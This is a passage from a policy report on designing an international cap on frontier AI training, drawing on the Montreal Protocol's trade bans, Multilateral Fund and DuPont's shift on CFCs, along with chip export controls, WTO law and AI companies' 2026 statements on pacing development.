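The United States could instead apply its chip export controls to states outside the agreement. China would gain access to advanced chips by joining and lose it by leaving, and Chinese companies would also have to stop selling chips to non-members. Article 4 worked this way, and the same arrangement would give China a reason to help enforce the limit.

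The American government has the legal means to start, because it reviews licence applications under the November rule case by case and could approve those for inspected data centres. According to BIS (2026), the agency that issued the rule, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Bessent runs the Treasury and leads the American side in the AI talks, so he would be offering to change controls he helped to create.

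In January the House passed a bill to restrict foreign adversaries' access to American technology through cloud computing, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. If Congress writes the controls into law, a president may no longer be able to lift them in exchange for concessions by changing a regulation.

A more serious difficulty is that a compute cap limits training models but not running them. China could use the chips it bought to run existing models for its armed forces, which would worry an American government that wants to stay ahead. China would also keep the chips if it later left the agreement. Selling them in batches would reduce the number it kept, but it would still have those already delivered.

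Renting chips to Chinese companies would be safer than selling them. If the chips were in inspected data centres in third countries, their owners could cut off access within hours of a serious violation. Inspectors could check that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training, and the United States wouldn't have handed over any hardware. The November rule currently makes this difficult, but licences could permit it. Beijing might object to depending on foreigners for an essential service, so a mixture of renting and gradual sales seems more realistic.

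Legal access could also make inspection easier, because Chinese companies that could buy or rent declared chips would have less reason to pay smugglers for hidden ones. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have already brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China, and inspectors would have to find them.

Trump has suggested that China could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once newer chips have overtaken them, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. That would give China a valuable concession without getting any restraint in return. Trump could instead make the sales conditional on China accepting inspections.

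### China's own chips

The offer will lose value as China learns to make better chips. South Korea's growing production of CFCs would eventually have reduced its need for imports, and India and China needed so few imports that the Montreal Protocol's trade bans alone didn't persuade them to join. China is less self-sufficient in chips than it was in CFCs, because Huawei still can't get enough high-bandwidth memory to come close to Nvidia's output.

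Even so, the controls can't cut China off completely. According to the Hindustan Times, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggling. If the new rule and better enforcement removed all of that, China would still have about 60% of the forecast total. If that remainder grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's computing power has recently, China would make up the difference in about five months.

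A five-month delay matters in a close race, but China might prefer it to a cap that lasted for years. The controls could hurt China more over time, because they also cover chip-making equipment and memory. But they also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, whose sales fund better chips. Nvidia has stopped shipping even the H200s that Washington had licensed for China, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

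The United States will probably get more in exchange for access to its chips in the next few years than later. If Huawei solved its memory problem, China would need American chips less and could also supply chips to states that had stayed out of the agreement.

### Whether world trade law would allow it

A ban on chip sales to non-parties would conflict with two basic rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article I of its main treaty on goods, the GATT, requires each member to give all other members the best treatment it gives any country. Article XI generally forbids bans on imports and exports. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans raised the same problem, but the OECD found that no country had challenged them by 1997. So many states had joined the protocol that few remained outside it to object.

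If somebody did complain, the parties could rely on the exception in Article XX for measures necessary to protect human life or health. They would have to show that no reasonable alternative restricted trade less, and that they weren't discriminating arbitrarily. An exemption like Montreal's paragraph 8 would help with both, because it would let a state that kept to the cap and accepted inspection buy chips without signing. The ban would then depend on a state's conduct rather than its membership. Another exception, for conserving natural resources, suited the ozone layer but wouldn't fit AI.

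Article XXI lets a member act to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as an emergency in international relations. The United States says each country can judge for itself when this applies. WTO panels have disagreed with this view since 2019, when one ruled that it could check whether such an emergency existed. China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO was not the right place to settle questions of national security.

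If the United States and China both signed the agreement, they could seek a stronger legal basis for trade restrictions through the UN Security Council. Article XXI also covers action that a country takes to meet its obligations under the UN Charter for keeping the peace. A binding Council resolution could create such an obligation by requiring all states to stop selling AI chips to non-parties. The resolution would need votes from at least nine of the Council's fifteen members and no veto from Russia, Britain or France. A ban on renting computing power would also have to satisfy the WTO's separate treaty on services, which contains similar exceptions for health and security.

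## Paying states to join through funds and technology transfer

Members of an agreement can ban trade with states that stay outside it, and they can also help states pay the costs of joining. The Montreal Protocol needed money most for India and China, which could make CFCs themselves and so had less to fear from a trade ban. An AI agreement could copy much of how the protocol's Multilateral Fund works, but its members would have to be far more careful about what they gave away.

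### Why India and China held out

The 1987 Montreal Protocol promised developing countries help in general terms but set up no way to provide it. According to *The Future of the Montreal Protocol* (Duval, 1999), India and China registered strong reservations, and Malaysia called the treaty "inequitable". Rich countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer while prospering from CFCs, and they now wanted poorer countries to do without the chemicals. India's environment minister demanded compensation for his country's lost chance to develop a CFC industry.

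China and India had a lot of leverage. The Montreal Protocol let a developing country increase its use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals to 0.3 kilograms per person. China had about 1.1 billion people in 1990 and India about 850 million, so together they could have used nearly 600,000 tonnes a year within that limit, around half of what the world had used in 1986. If they had stayed out of the protocol, they would have had no limit.

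In June 1990 the parties agreed to create the fund. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

### How the Multilateral Fund works

Richer parties pay into the fund in proportion to their assessed shares of the UN budget, which depend mainly on national income. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* requires this money to be additional to other aid. Developing countries can receive it if they stay below the limit per person.

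The fund covers "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying over carrying on as before. Suppose a refrigerator factory spends $1 million on equipment for a new coolant, $100,000 on a licence and $100,000 on training, and then saves $200,000 because the new coolant is cheaper. Its incremental cost is $1 million. "Agreed" means the fund has to approve the sum first.

For CFCs and the other chemicals controlled early on, the fund doesn't pay to convert equipment that a factory installed after July 1995. It has set later cut-off dates for the chemicals that replaced them. Without such dates, companies could build plants just to get paid for converting them. Something similar happened under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, whose carbon market rewarded factories for destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making a common coolant. The rewards were so generous that some factories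 appear to have made more of the coolant just to have more HFC-23 to destroy. An AI fund that paid owners to give up training clusters would need a cut-off date that fell before negotiations began.

An executive committee with seven members from each side approves the projects. If all the parties can't reach consensus on a decision about the fund, it needs two-thirds of the votes, including majorities of both the developing countries and the others. The fund has helped 144 countries, and Banerjee (2025), in *Montreal Protocol*, counts 198 parties. Recipients could therefore reach two-thirds on their own, and without the requirement for a majority in each group, they could decide how much donors pay. The same requirement stops donors from changing the terms of the funding without the recipients' consent.

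The fund works together with a grace period that let developing countries delay each of the original controls by ten years. Rich countries had to stop using CFCs by 1996, apart from a few essential uses, and developing countries by 2010. During the delay, substitutes became cheaper and the fund had time to pay for conversions. However, a country's starting level depended partly on its average use in 1995–97, so using more in those years could raise its limit. In 1996 Chinese planners aimed for a 30% increase in refrigerators that used CFCs. Duval doesn't attribute this to the formula, and rising demand may explain it.

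The total cost has been modest. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports $4.5 billion in grants for 10,584 projects, an average of about $425,000 each. China has received the most. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay it $150 million to close its CFC factories in stages, with each instalment depending on audits of their output. In 2013 the fund approved up to $385 million to end China's production of HCFCs, the chemicals that had replaced many CFCs. Together, these two awards could come to about 12% of the fund's total grants.

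Inspection was still necessary after the fund paid for factories to close. The illegal CFC-11 production that investigators traced to China in 2018 took place years after the country had used the fund's money to close its registered factories.

### When donors don't pay

By October 1994, donors had pledged $393 million and paid only $216 million, of which the fund had spent just $25 million. India threatened to leave. Donors eventually paid around 88% of what they owed for 1991–95, according to Duval.

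The United States has argued that contributions are not legally binding. Duval thinks the case that they are binding is very strong, because the protocol says that richer parties "shall" finance the fund and only encourages others to contribute. At a meeting in 1992, the parties couldn't agree to list non-payment as a violation, so a donor that doesn't pay is unlikely to face a penalty.

Under Article 5, developing countries' compliance depends on receiving money and technology. A country that can't meet its limits because this help hasn't come may notify the other parties, who then decide what to do. Nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against it until the parties meet.

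Letting a country exceed its training cap when a payment is late would be dangerous in an AI agreement. A few extra tonnes of CFCs do a little extra damage, but a country training above the cap might complete a dangerous system. Donors should instead pay several years' contributions in advance into an account they can't withdraw from. A recipient could then claim money it was owed without gaining permission to train above the cap.

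The fund's latest budget shows why advance payment matters. In Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, but the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the protocol, says $335 million of this is unspent money from earlier years. The parties' expert panel had estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, so the budget covers 41% to 57% of the estimated need. The previous three-year budget was $965 million, according to the Multilateral Fund. The unspent money suggests that slow projects are part of the problem, but donors are also cutting back. E&E News' *5 things to know about Trump’s attacks on the Montreal Protocol* considers an American withdrawal unlikely but warns that cuts to international funding could hobble the treaty.

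The earlier example of ten states helps to explain why donors are tempted to stop paying. That coalition ended at four members because each further state would lose 7 by joining. The four could pay each of the six outsiders 7 to join, which would cost them 42 in total, or 10.5 each. With all ten states inside, each donor would end up with

20 − 10.5 = 9.5

compared with 2 before. Everyone gains, but any one donor could do better still by leaving. The other three would then have to pay 14 each and would be left with

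27 − 10 − 14 = 3

That is still better than getting nothing if the agreement collapsed, so the remaining donors would probably keep paying, and the donor that left would get 27. Payments can therefore bring in the outsiders but also create a new free-rider problem among the donors.

### Nuclear help and India's 1974 test

The ozone fund paid for substitutes. A factory that has switched to a new coolant no longer needs CFCs, and its owner may then convert more of the business. In Brazil, companies are converting entire product lines beyond what the fund pays for, according to Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*, a press release from one of the agencies that run the projects.

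The NPT's offer was riskier. Its members promised each other the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear technology, but some of the equipment and knowledge used to produce electricity can also help to produce a bomb.

India showed that a state could use technology supplied for peaceful purposes to make a nuclear explosive. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply it with a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed. India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes but didn't have to accept international inspections. It then built its own plant to separate plutonium from the reactor's used fuel, and in 1974 exploded a nuclear device made with that plutonium. India said it had kept its promise because this was a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

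The test shows the risk a supplier takes in relying on a promise about how the recipient will use a technology. It doesn't show that the NPT's bargain failed, because India wasn't a party to the treaty and the deal was older than the treaty. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules for sales. In 1992 the group decided to supply reactors only to states that let inspectors check all their nuclear material, with an exception for the recognised nuclear powers.

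Much nuclear assistance is of no use to a weapons programme. The IAEA helps countries treat cancer with radiation, and in the 1990s it helped Zanzibar eliminate the tsetse fly, which spreads disease in cattle, by releasing sterilised males. Suppliers can also reduce the risk from power reactors. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's reactor at Bushehr and agreed to take back the used fuel, so Iran gets the electricity without keeping the plutonium it contains. Negotiators on AI could similarly look for ways to share a benefit without sharing the means of producing it.

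### The seabed rules that drove rich states away

The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention instead required companies to share their technology. It created an international authority to control mining of the deep seabed, where potato-sized lumps of rock contain nickel, copper and cobalt. The authority would have its own mining company, called the Enterprise. A private company that wanted to mine had to promise to make its technology available to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise couldn't buy equivalent technology on the open market. This duty could also benefit developing countries.

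Ronald Reagan refused to sign the convention, and the compulsory transfer of technology was one of his main objections. He also disliked the limits on production and the authority's voting rules. Most other industrial states delayed joining too. In 1994, shortly before the convention took effect, governments adopted a new agreement on seabed mining that removed the compulsory transfers and left the Enterprise and developing countries to obtain technology on the open market or through joint ventures.

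Germany, Japan, France and Britain all joined between 1994 and 1997. The United States signed the new agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it, so removing a bad clause didn't bring in every state that had objected to it. An AI agreement that forced American companies to hand over their models would face the same resistance from the United States, which has the most to hand over.

The Montreal Protocol requires less. Under Article 10A, parties must take "every practicable step" to transfer substitutes on fair terms, and the protocol's fund can help pay for licences. A company may refuse to sell or ask too high a price, but it has no reason to lobby its government against the whole treaty.

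### Why an AI fund couldn't just cover costs

A fund that paid only incremental costs would have little to offer most countries, because a compute cap would cost them little beyond registering chips and hosting inspectors. These costs are still worth paying, because the other parties benefit from the registration and inspections. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund has started to do something similar, setting aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects that monitor the atmosphere, according to its *Landmark decisions define 98th meeting executive committee*. But a country won't join an agreement just to have these costs covered, and would want some benefit from AI in return.

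A country with serious plans to develop AI is in the opposite position. Under the cap, it would give up an industry it hasn't built yet, and nobody can say what that industry would have been worth. India made the same kind of claim about CFCs, and the parties settled it by paying for conversions but not for lost opportunities. For AI, the lost opportunity would be most of the cost, so the parties to an AI agreement would have to bargain over a figure.

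The cap should apply to every country from the start, though poorer countries could get extra time for duties such as passing detailed laws or registering small clusters. Under the ozone rules, a ceiling per person kept the damage from each latecomer small, but a single large training run might be dangerous in any country. Poorer countries could afford such a run, since 10²⁴ FLOP takes a thousand H100s about 29 days and costs $1.4 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. If the cap had grace periods, foreign companies could also move their training to whichever country had the longest one.

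### What the parties could share

The options differ greatly in cost and in how much they would help a recipient train a prohibited system. The table uses a price of about $31,000 per H100, which is implied by the figures earlier in the report.

| Offer | Approximate cost | Help with prohibited training | Safer way to provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing models | Almost nothing to copy; computation to run | High if the recipient gets the weights | Access over the internet |
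| Computing for inference | $300 million for 10,000 H100s, plus buildings and power | High if the chips can work together | Small groups of chips with slow connections |
| Medical and scientific tools | Often low once somebody has built them | Low, though some biological tools carry other dangers | Separate tools, each reviewed before release |
| Cash | Whatever the parties agree | Depends on whether it can buy or rent chips | Instalments after inspections |
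| Share in a joint project | Hundreds of millions of dollars per leading system, plus the data centre | High for staff who learn the methods | A share of the income and services |

Giving a country the weights of a strong model would be cheap but hard to reverse. Its engineers could train the model further, and even 16 unmonitored chips could exceed the MIRI draft's limit for such modifications in about six months. Access over the internet is safer because the provider keeps the weights and can see how people use the model. A customer could still train a smaller model on its answers, so the provider would have to watch for suspiciously large numbers of questions.

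Recipients would worry that the provider could cut them off. The American export rules that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 make this fear reasonable. States with nuclear power faced a similar problem with reactor fuel, so the IAEA created a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. A member can buy from it if its normal supply fails for political reasons. The reserve cost about $150 million to set up and run. The parties to an AI agreement could keep approved models in inspected data centres in several countries and agree that only a confirmed violation could end a member's access.

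Some countries would still want computers on their own soil, but giving them ordinary clusters would be risky because 10,000 connected H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. The design described earlier, with groups of 128 chips and slow connections between them, would be much safer. The same 10,000 chips would make 78 groups costing about $4 million each, and a single group would need months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Hospitals and schools could use the chips normally, since they don't need to train large models. Inspectors would have to keep monitoring each group, because it could still exceed the 10²³ limit for modifying an existing model in about three weeks.

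Medical and scientific tools are the closest thing in AI to sterilised flies. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, and researchers anywhere can use its database of more than 200 million predictions for free. Such a database gives a laboratory useful results but no practice in training a general-purpose model. But because everyone can already use it, countries gain nothing extra from it by joining. The parties could offer members things that outsiders wouldn't get for free, such as trained staff, equipment and new tools for their own crops and diseases.

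Cash is the most flexible offer and the easiest to misuse, since a state could spend it on training. A run that reaches the MIRI cap would cost $1.4 million, about as much as three average ozone projects. The risk depends mainly on chip controls, because money is little help if no supplier will sell or rent chips without inspection. Where those controls are weak, the fund should pay after inspectors have confirmed compliance, as the ozone fund did with China's CFC factories.

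A joint project would give its members more influence than any other offer, but its staff might take home what they learned. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a Dutch contractor of Urenco, a uranium enrichment company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme.

Owning a share without access to the technology avoids that risk but may disappoint the owner. Before its 1979 revolution, Iran bought an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France, but never received any enriched uranium from it. Iranian officials later cited this as a reason to enrich uranium at home. A country with a financial share in an AI project should therefore receive services from the start, and the contract should specify what it gets if the other owners stop providing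 them.

The best package for most countries would combine guaranteed access to models, tools for local needs and small inspected clusters, but it wouldn't satisfy everyone. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports the UN scientific panel's view that the divide between countries comes from their capacity to influence how AI develops as well as from their access to it. A country that wants to shape the technology could reasonably see free access to foreign models as a form of dependence. Giving it a vote on how the fund and the approved models are run, with votes divided as they are in the ozone fund, would give it some influence without the ability to train a prohibited system.

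### The offers on the table in 2026

Poorer countries can already get help with AI without promising to limit anything. In July, China published an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025 and will probably host in Shanghai.

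China's offer responds to a demand from governments. Before the first UN dialogue on AI governance in July, they were the only group to rank capacity-building as their top priority, while most other participants put safety first. But the plan includes some of the inputs that a training agreement would control. If help with computing means large data centres, for example, it could supply chips to states that later refuse to join. If China signed a training limit, it would have to attach inspections to this aid.

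The American offer focuses on supply chains. Under its Pax Silica initiative, the State Department plans three agreements, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, for a system that records the origin of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals and speeds up their shipment. A pilot will start with Panama's ports and customs authorities. The sums are small, but the United States is paying another country to help keep the kind of records an AI agreement would need to trace chips.

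As long as each power wants other countries to rely on its technology, it has reason to give them benefits without conditions. Membership would then have to offer a country more than it could get by seeking competing offers from the two powers. If both powers signed, they could reserve their most valuable help for members. Each would give up some influence over the countries that rely on it, which may be harder for them than paying for the help.

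The UN has proposed a common fund instead. Its advisory body on AI recommended one in 2024, and in February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called for $3 billion to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. Tanner and colleagues report that in July he also called for guaranteed access for developing countries. The $3 billion is two-thirds of what the ozone fund has granted since 1991, but it would buy only about 100,000 H100s, with nothing left for electricity or staff. The proposal doesn't require recipients to accept a training limit, but the parties to an agreement could contribute to such a fund on that condition.

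The United States and China would first have to agree on who pays. The ozone fund treats China as a developing country, so China receives money and has no duty to contribute. In an AI fund it would have to be a donor, since it is one of the two states that most need the others to join. Under the UN's current scale, the United States would pay 22% and China 20%. If contributions followed computing power instead, the United States would pay about 75% and China about 15%, based on the UN panel's estimate of their shares of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. For a fund of $1 billion a year, the American share would be $220 million by the first method and about $750 million by the second, so the United States would favour the first and China the second.

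A charge on new chips could avoid part of this argument and reduce the risk of late payments. The parties would already be recording each chip at the factory and could collect the money there. A 1% charge on ten million H100s would raise about $3 billion without a yearly vote in Congress. Buyers would pay most of it, so those who bought the most computing power would contribute the most. However, an effective limit on training could reduce demand for chips and lower this income, so the fund would need a reserve.

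## Giving companies an alternative to frontier training

Payments from a fund would go to governments, but companies earn the money from frontier AI and can lobby against an agreement that threatens that income. The main producers of CFCs resisted limits for about ten years, then came to support them partly because they expected to profit from selling substitutes. AI companies would be easier to win over if they also had another product to sell.

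### How DuPont changed its position

The American chemical company DuPont was the world's largest CFC producer. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how its policy developed. After two chemists suggested in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, DuPont and other producers paid for research and asked Congress to wait for the results. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. It also warned that the industries involved contributed $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed 200,000 people.

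In 1975, before the United States banned most CFC aerosols, Johnson Wax, which made household products, said it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed. European producers went on selling CFC aerosols after the US ban. Because of the ban, American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. When US regulators proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped set up a lobby group to oppose them. Political pressure for limits soon faded, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

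In 1985 British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. In September 1986 DuPont said it still saw no immediate danger from current CFC emissions but supported a worldwide limit on them. The company backed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, though it opposed the complete phase-out within ten years that American regulators wanted.

In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, said the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts in CFCs. Three weeks later the company announced that it would stop making the most damaging CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. DuPont did not give a date.

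### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont said it had followed the science. This fits the timing of its 1988 announcement, which came about a week after an international panel that included a DuPont scientist reported that ozone had already fallen by up to 3% over populated parts of the United States and Europe. Science explains the 1986 decision less well. DuPont's researchers had calculated that growing production would eventually do serious damage, but scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole.

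Profit is another explanation for DuPont's support for limits on CFCs. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skills to make them. Refrigerator manufacturers could absorb the higher price because the chemical was a small part of a refrigerator's cost. But they had no reason to pay it while CFCs were still on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for the substitutes.

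DuPont's original CFC patents expired in the 1940s, much too early to explain its 1986 decision, although people sometimes cite their expiry as another reason for it. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part.

DuPont also feared that the United States would again act alone. In 1986 American regulators said that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. DuPont's environmental manager for CFCs thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry moved first. The company had learned from the aerosol ban how much such rules could cost it if European producers didn't face them too. It supported the protocol only after American officials assured it that the treaty would give those producers no advantage.

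Fear of American rules probably best explains why DuPont changed its policy in 1986. The company had known about possible substitutes since 1980, and the prospect of selling them had not been enough to change its position. The expected profits made a limit easier to accept, and the 1988 findings made the company move faster.

AI companies might support an international limit once they expect a national one. The new Congress makes American rules more likely, but companies will probably say that such rules would help China. DuPont made a similar argument about Europe, and later supported a treaty that covered both the United States and Europe.

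### Whether substitutes already existed

Substitutes for CFCs were only partly ready when the Montreal Protocol was agreed, though many accounts attribute its success to their availability. Chemists had known the main candidate molecules for decades, and producers already made one of them, HCFC-22, in large quantities. But its toxicity ruled it out for many uses, and other candidates still needed safety tests, factories and redesigned equipment. In 1986 DuPont estimated that it could introduce alternatives in volume within about five years if it had the right incentives.

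Shortly after the treaty was signed, DuPont had workable substitutes for foam packaging and for cleaning electronics, but in March 1988 it said it still needed up to five years for refrigeration. *Lessons from Ozone*, a popular retelling, is therefore only partly right that the company announced workable substitutes soon after the signing.

To test whether the treaty encouraged invention, the economist Eugenie Dugoua searched American patents and scientific articles for the names of 14 potential substitutes (*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, 2023). For comparison, she used hazardous air pollutants such as benzene, which have similar industrial uses but nothing to do with ozone. She chose the 28 whose patent or article counts had followed trends most similar to those of the substitutes before 1987.

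After 1987, each substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year than expected from the comparison group, an increase of almost 400%. Articles rose by more than 500%. But about 40% of the patents named more than one substitute, so this method counted some patents more than once. Dugoua also counted each patent once and compared the total with a weighted mix of pollutants. This gave increases of about 135% for patents and about 180% for articles, which are the safer figures to quote.

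She also checked whether companies had been hiding finished inventions. If they had, they would probably have rushed to patent them as soon as governments signed the treaty. Instead, patents increased gradually over several years. DuPont and its competitor Allied did file some influential patents within weeks, so they may have had a head start on particular technologies.

The study can't isolate the effect of the 1987 text, because its estimates also include the effects of later ratifications, stricter amendments and American law. The scientific findings of 1988 may also have contributed, since they concerned CFCs and not the comparison chemicals. Dugoua found a similar rise in patents for substitutes that consumers never encountered, so pressure from shoppers probably wasn't the main cause. But companies could still have read the 1988 findings and expected tougher rules.

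Dugoua concludes that a modest but binding treaty can make a stricter one possible. The original Montreal Protocol required a 50% cut in CFCs. As companies developed substitutes, a complete ban became cheaper, and governments agreed to one within a few years.

The coolants that replaced CFCs did the same job with less harm to the ozone layer. A compute cap would also encourage invention, but the inventions could weaken the cap, because the most obvious substitute for computation is a better algorithm. Negotiators would therefore have to encourage research into safer products while restricting some research into more efficient training.

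### What could replace frontier training

DuPont could afford to give up CFCs, which brought in only 2.2% of its revenue in 1986, according to Dugoua. Google and Meta are in a similar position because they earn most of their revenue from advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling access to advanced models, so they would need to replace a much larger share of their revenue.

AI companies could keep selling the models they already have. Under a training cap as low as the MIRI draft's, the owners of today's largest models would compete with one another but face few newcomers until better algorithms let smaller training runs produce comparable models.

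Limits on CFC production also threatened to give existing producers extra profits, and in 1990 Congress taxed part of those profits. Governments could tax AI companies' extra profits in the same way and put the money into the compliance fund. But most owners of the largest models are American, so China might see a low cap as a way to protect American companies. A higher cap would be fairer to newcomers and less profitable for the current leaders.

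Companies may not be able to charge high prices for existing models for long, though. The Los Angeles Times' *China’s AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a ‘death zone’* (2026) cites a test in which one complex task cost $3.15 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $0.03 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Anthropic can charge so much more only as long as customers think its model is better. If a cap stopped Anthropic from improving the model while competitors caught up, it would have to cut its prices.

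Companies could also compete to make inference cheaper. Chip makers and data centre owners might support this, since lower prices would bring in more users. But much of the benefit would go to customers, and developers could get around a training cap by using the cheaper computation to run models for longer.

Specialised scientific systems would be safer, and a company could sell tools for designing drugs or materials without training a more capable general model. But the companies that give up frontier training might lose these sales to others. Of the firms that patented CFC substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before. DuPont also lost business when electronics manufacturers switched from CFCs to water-based solutions for cleaning circuit boards, or changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. Similarly, a drug company might build its own AI tools instead of buying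 them from OpenAI.

Safety engineering has the advantage that an agreement would create demand for it. Data centres would need monitoring equipment, and developers would need better security and independent tests. More reliable models might also sell to hospitals and banks that don't trust current ones. But nobody has shown that this work could earn enough to replace the income investors expect from stronger models.

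### When greater capability is the product

A refrigerator with a new coolant keeps food just as cold, but AI customers often pay for capability itself, and a limit would deny them the models they might value most. A system that could do weeks of skilled work without supervision would be very valuable to employers, but it might also be dangerous enough for governments to want to prevent it. None of the alternatives above resolves this conflict.

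Companies could still gain from a limit that bound their competitors. Suppose two companies each decide whether to spend 10 on training a new model. If only one trains, it takes customers worth 15 from the other. A company that trains also earns *m* from new uses that older models couldn't serve. The payoffs to the first company are:

| | Second company holds back | Second company trains |
|---|---|---|
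| **First company holds back** | 0 | −15 |
| **First company trains** | 5 + *m* | *m* − 10 |

Each company does better by training, whatever the other does. If *m* is 4, both train and both lose 6, so a binding limit on both would save each 6. If *m* is 30, each gains 20 by training, and both would oppose a limit. Companies should therefore support a limit only if new models mostly take customers from competitors and do little to expand the market.

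The evidence is mixed on whether companies could do well without frontier training. Many users have moved from expensive frontier models to cheaper ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. This suggests that older capabilities are enough for much everyday work. But investors seem to expect more growth. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, recently raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion. Quartz reported that Amodei, in an essay earlier in 2026, called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap".

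Other businesses might support a limit even if every AI company would lose from it. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend that environmentalists look for companies that regulation would help. In AI, these could include developers of cheap models, makers of monitoring equipment and software companies that build on existing models. But DuPont led its market and was also likely to gain from regulation. The leading AI companies have more to lose, and probably have more political influence than the companies likely to gain.

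### What companies and their staff said in 2026

In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment.

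The headline on Gold's article goes further than the letter, which asks for the means to slow down but doesn't say companies should do so now. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, points out that this let people sign even if they weren't yet convinced a slowdown was needed.

The signatories' comments confirm that they disagree. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. His colleague Shantanu Jain says, much in line with the table above, that each company and country has an interest in accelerating, even if humanity would be better off with slower progress, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta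 staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*.

The letter is therefore good evidence of support for verification research, but weak evidence of support for a compute cap. It also represents only its signatories, not everyone at their companies.

Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that leading companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Elon Musk replied that Amodei was right, and Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. But Anthropic's immediate commitment was to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which could help enforce a limit but doesn't set one.

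In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei also says that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. With a lead of around seven months, that limit would rule out a long pause unless China joined in.

Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei wants Washington to withhold AI chips and chip-making equipment from China. If the United States adopted that policy permanently, it couldn't offer China chips in return for accepting inspections.

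Chinese state media questioned the executives' motives. The Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) says the same companies are still adding computing power, developing new models and preparing to sell shares to the public. The newspaper has its own reasons to criticise them, but its argument has some force. A company that supports a slowdown while expanding as fast as it can may be willing to slow down only if others do, in which case it could want a binding agreement. It may also just want to look responsible without giving anything up.

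Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed with Amodei, suggesting in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. A delay like this lets one company fix a problem with one model, but its competitors can carry on.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. It is voluntary and doesn't cap training. The auditors could give governments some practice in checking companies' claims, but China would have little reason to rely on a domestic American promise that has no legal force.

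Chinese developers have shown little interest in slowing down. They released 16 models in one month around the time of Amodei's appeal, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. Chang (2026) reports in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* that they are also building much larger models while competing on price.

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post in which Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, explains his own view. He expects AI to match his skills within a year, but says other companies would build the same systems even if he stopped working. He doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make advanced AI open and cheap, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced systems.

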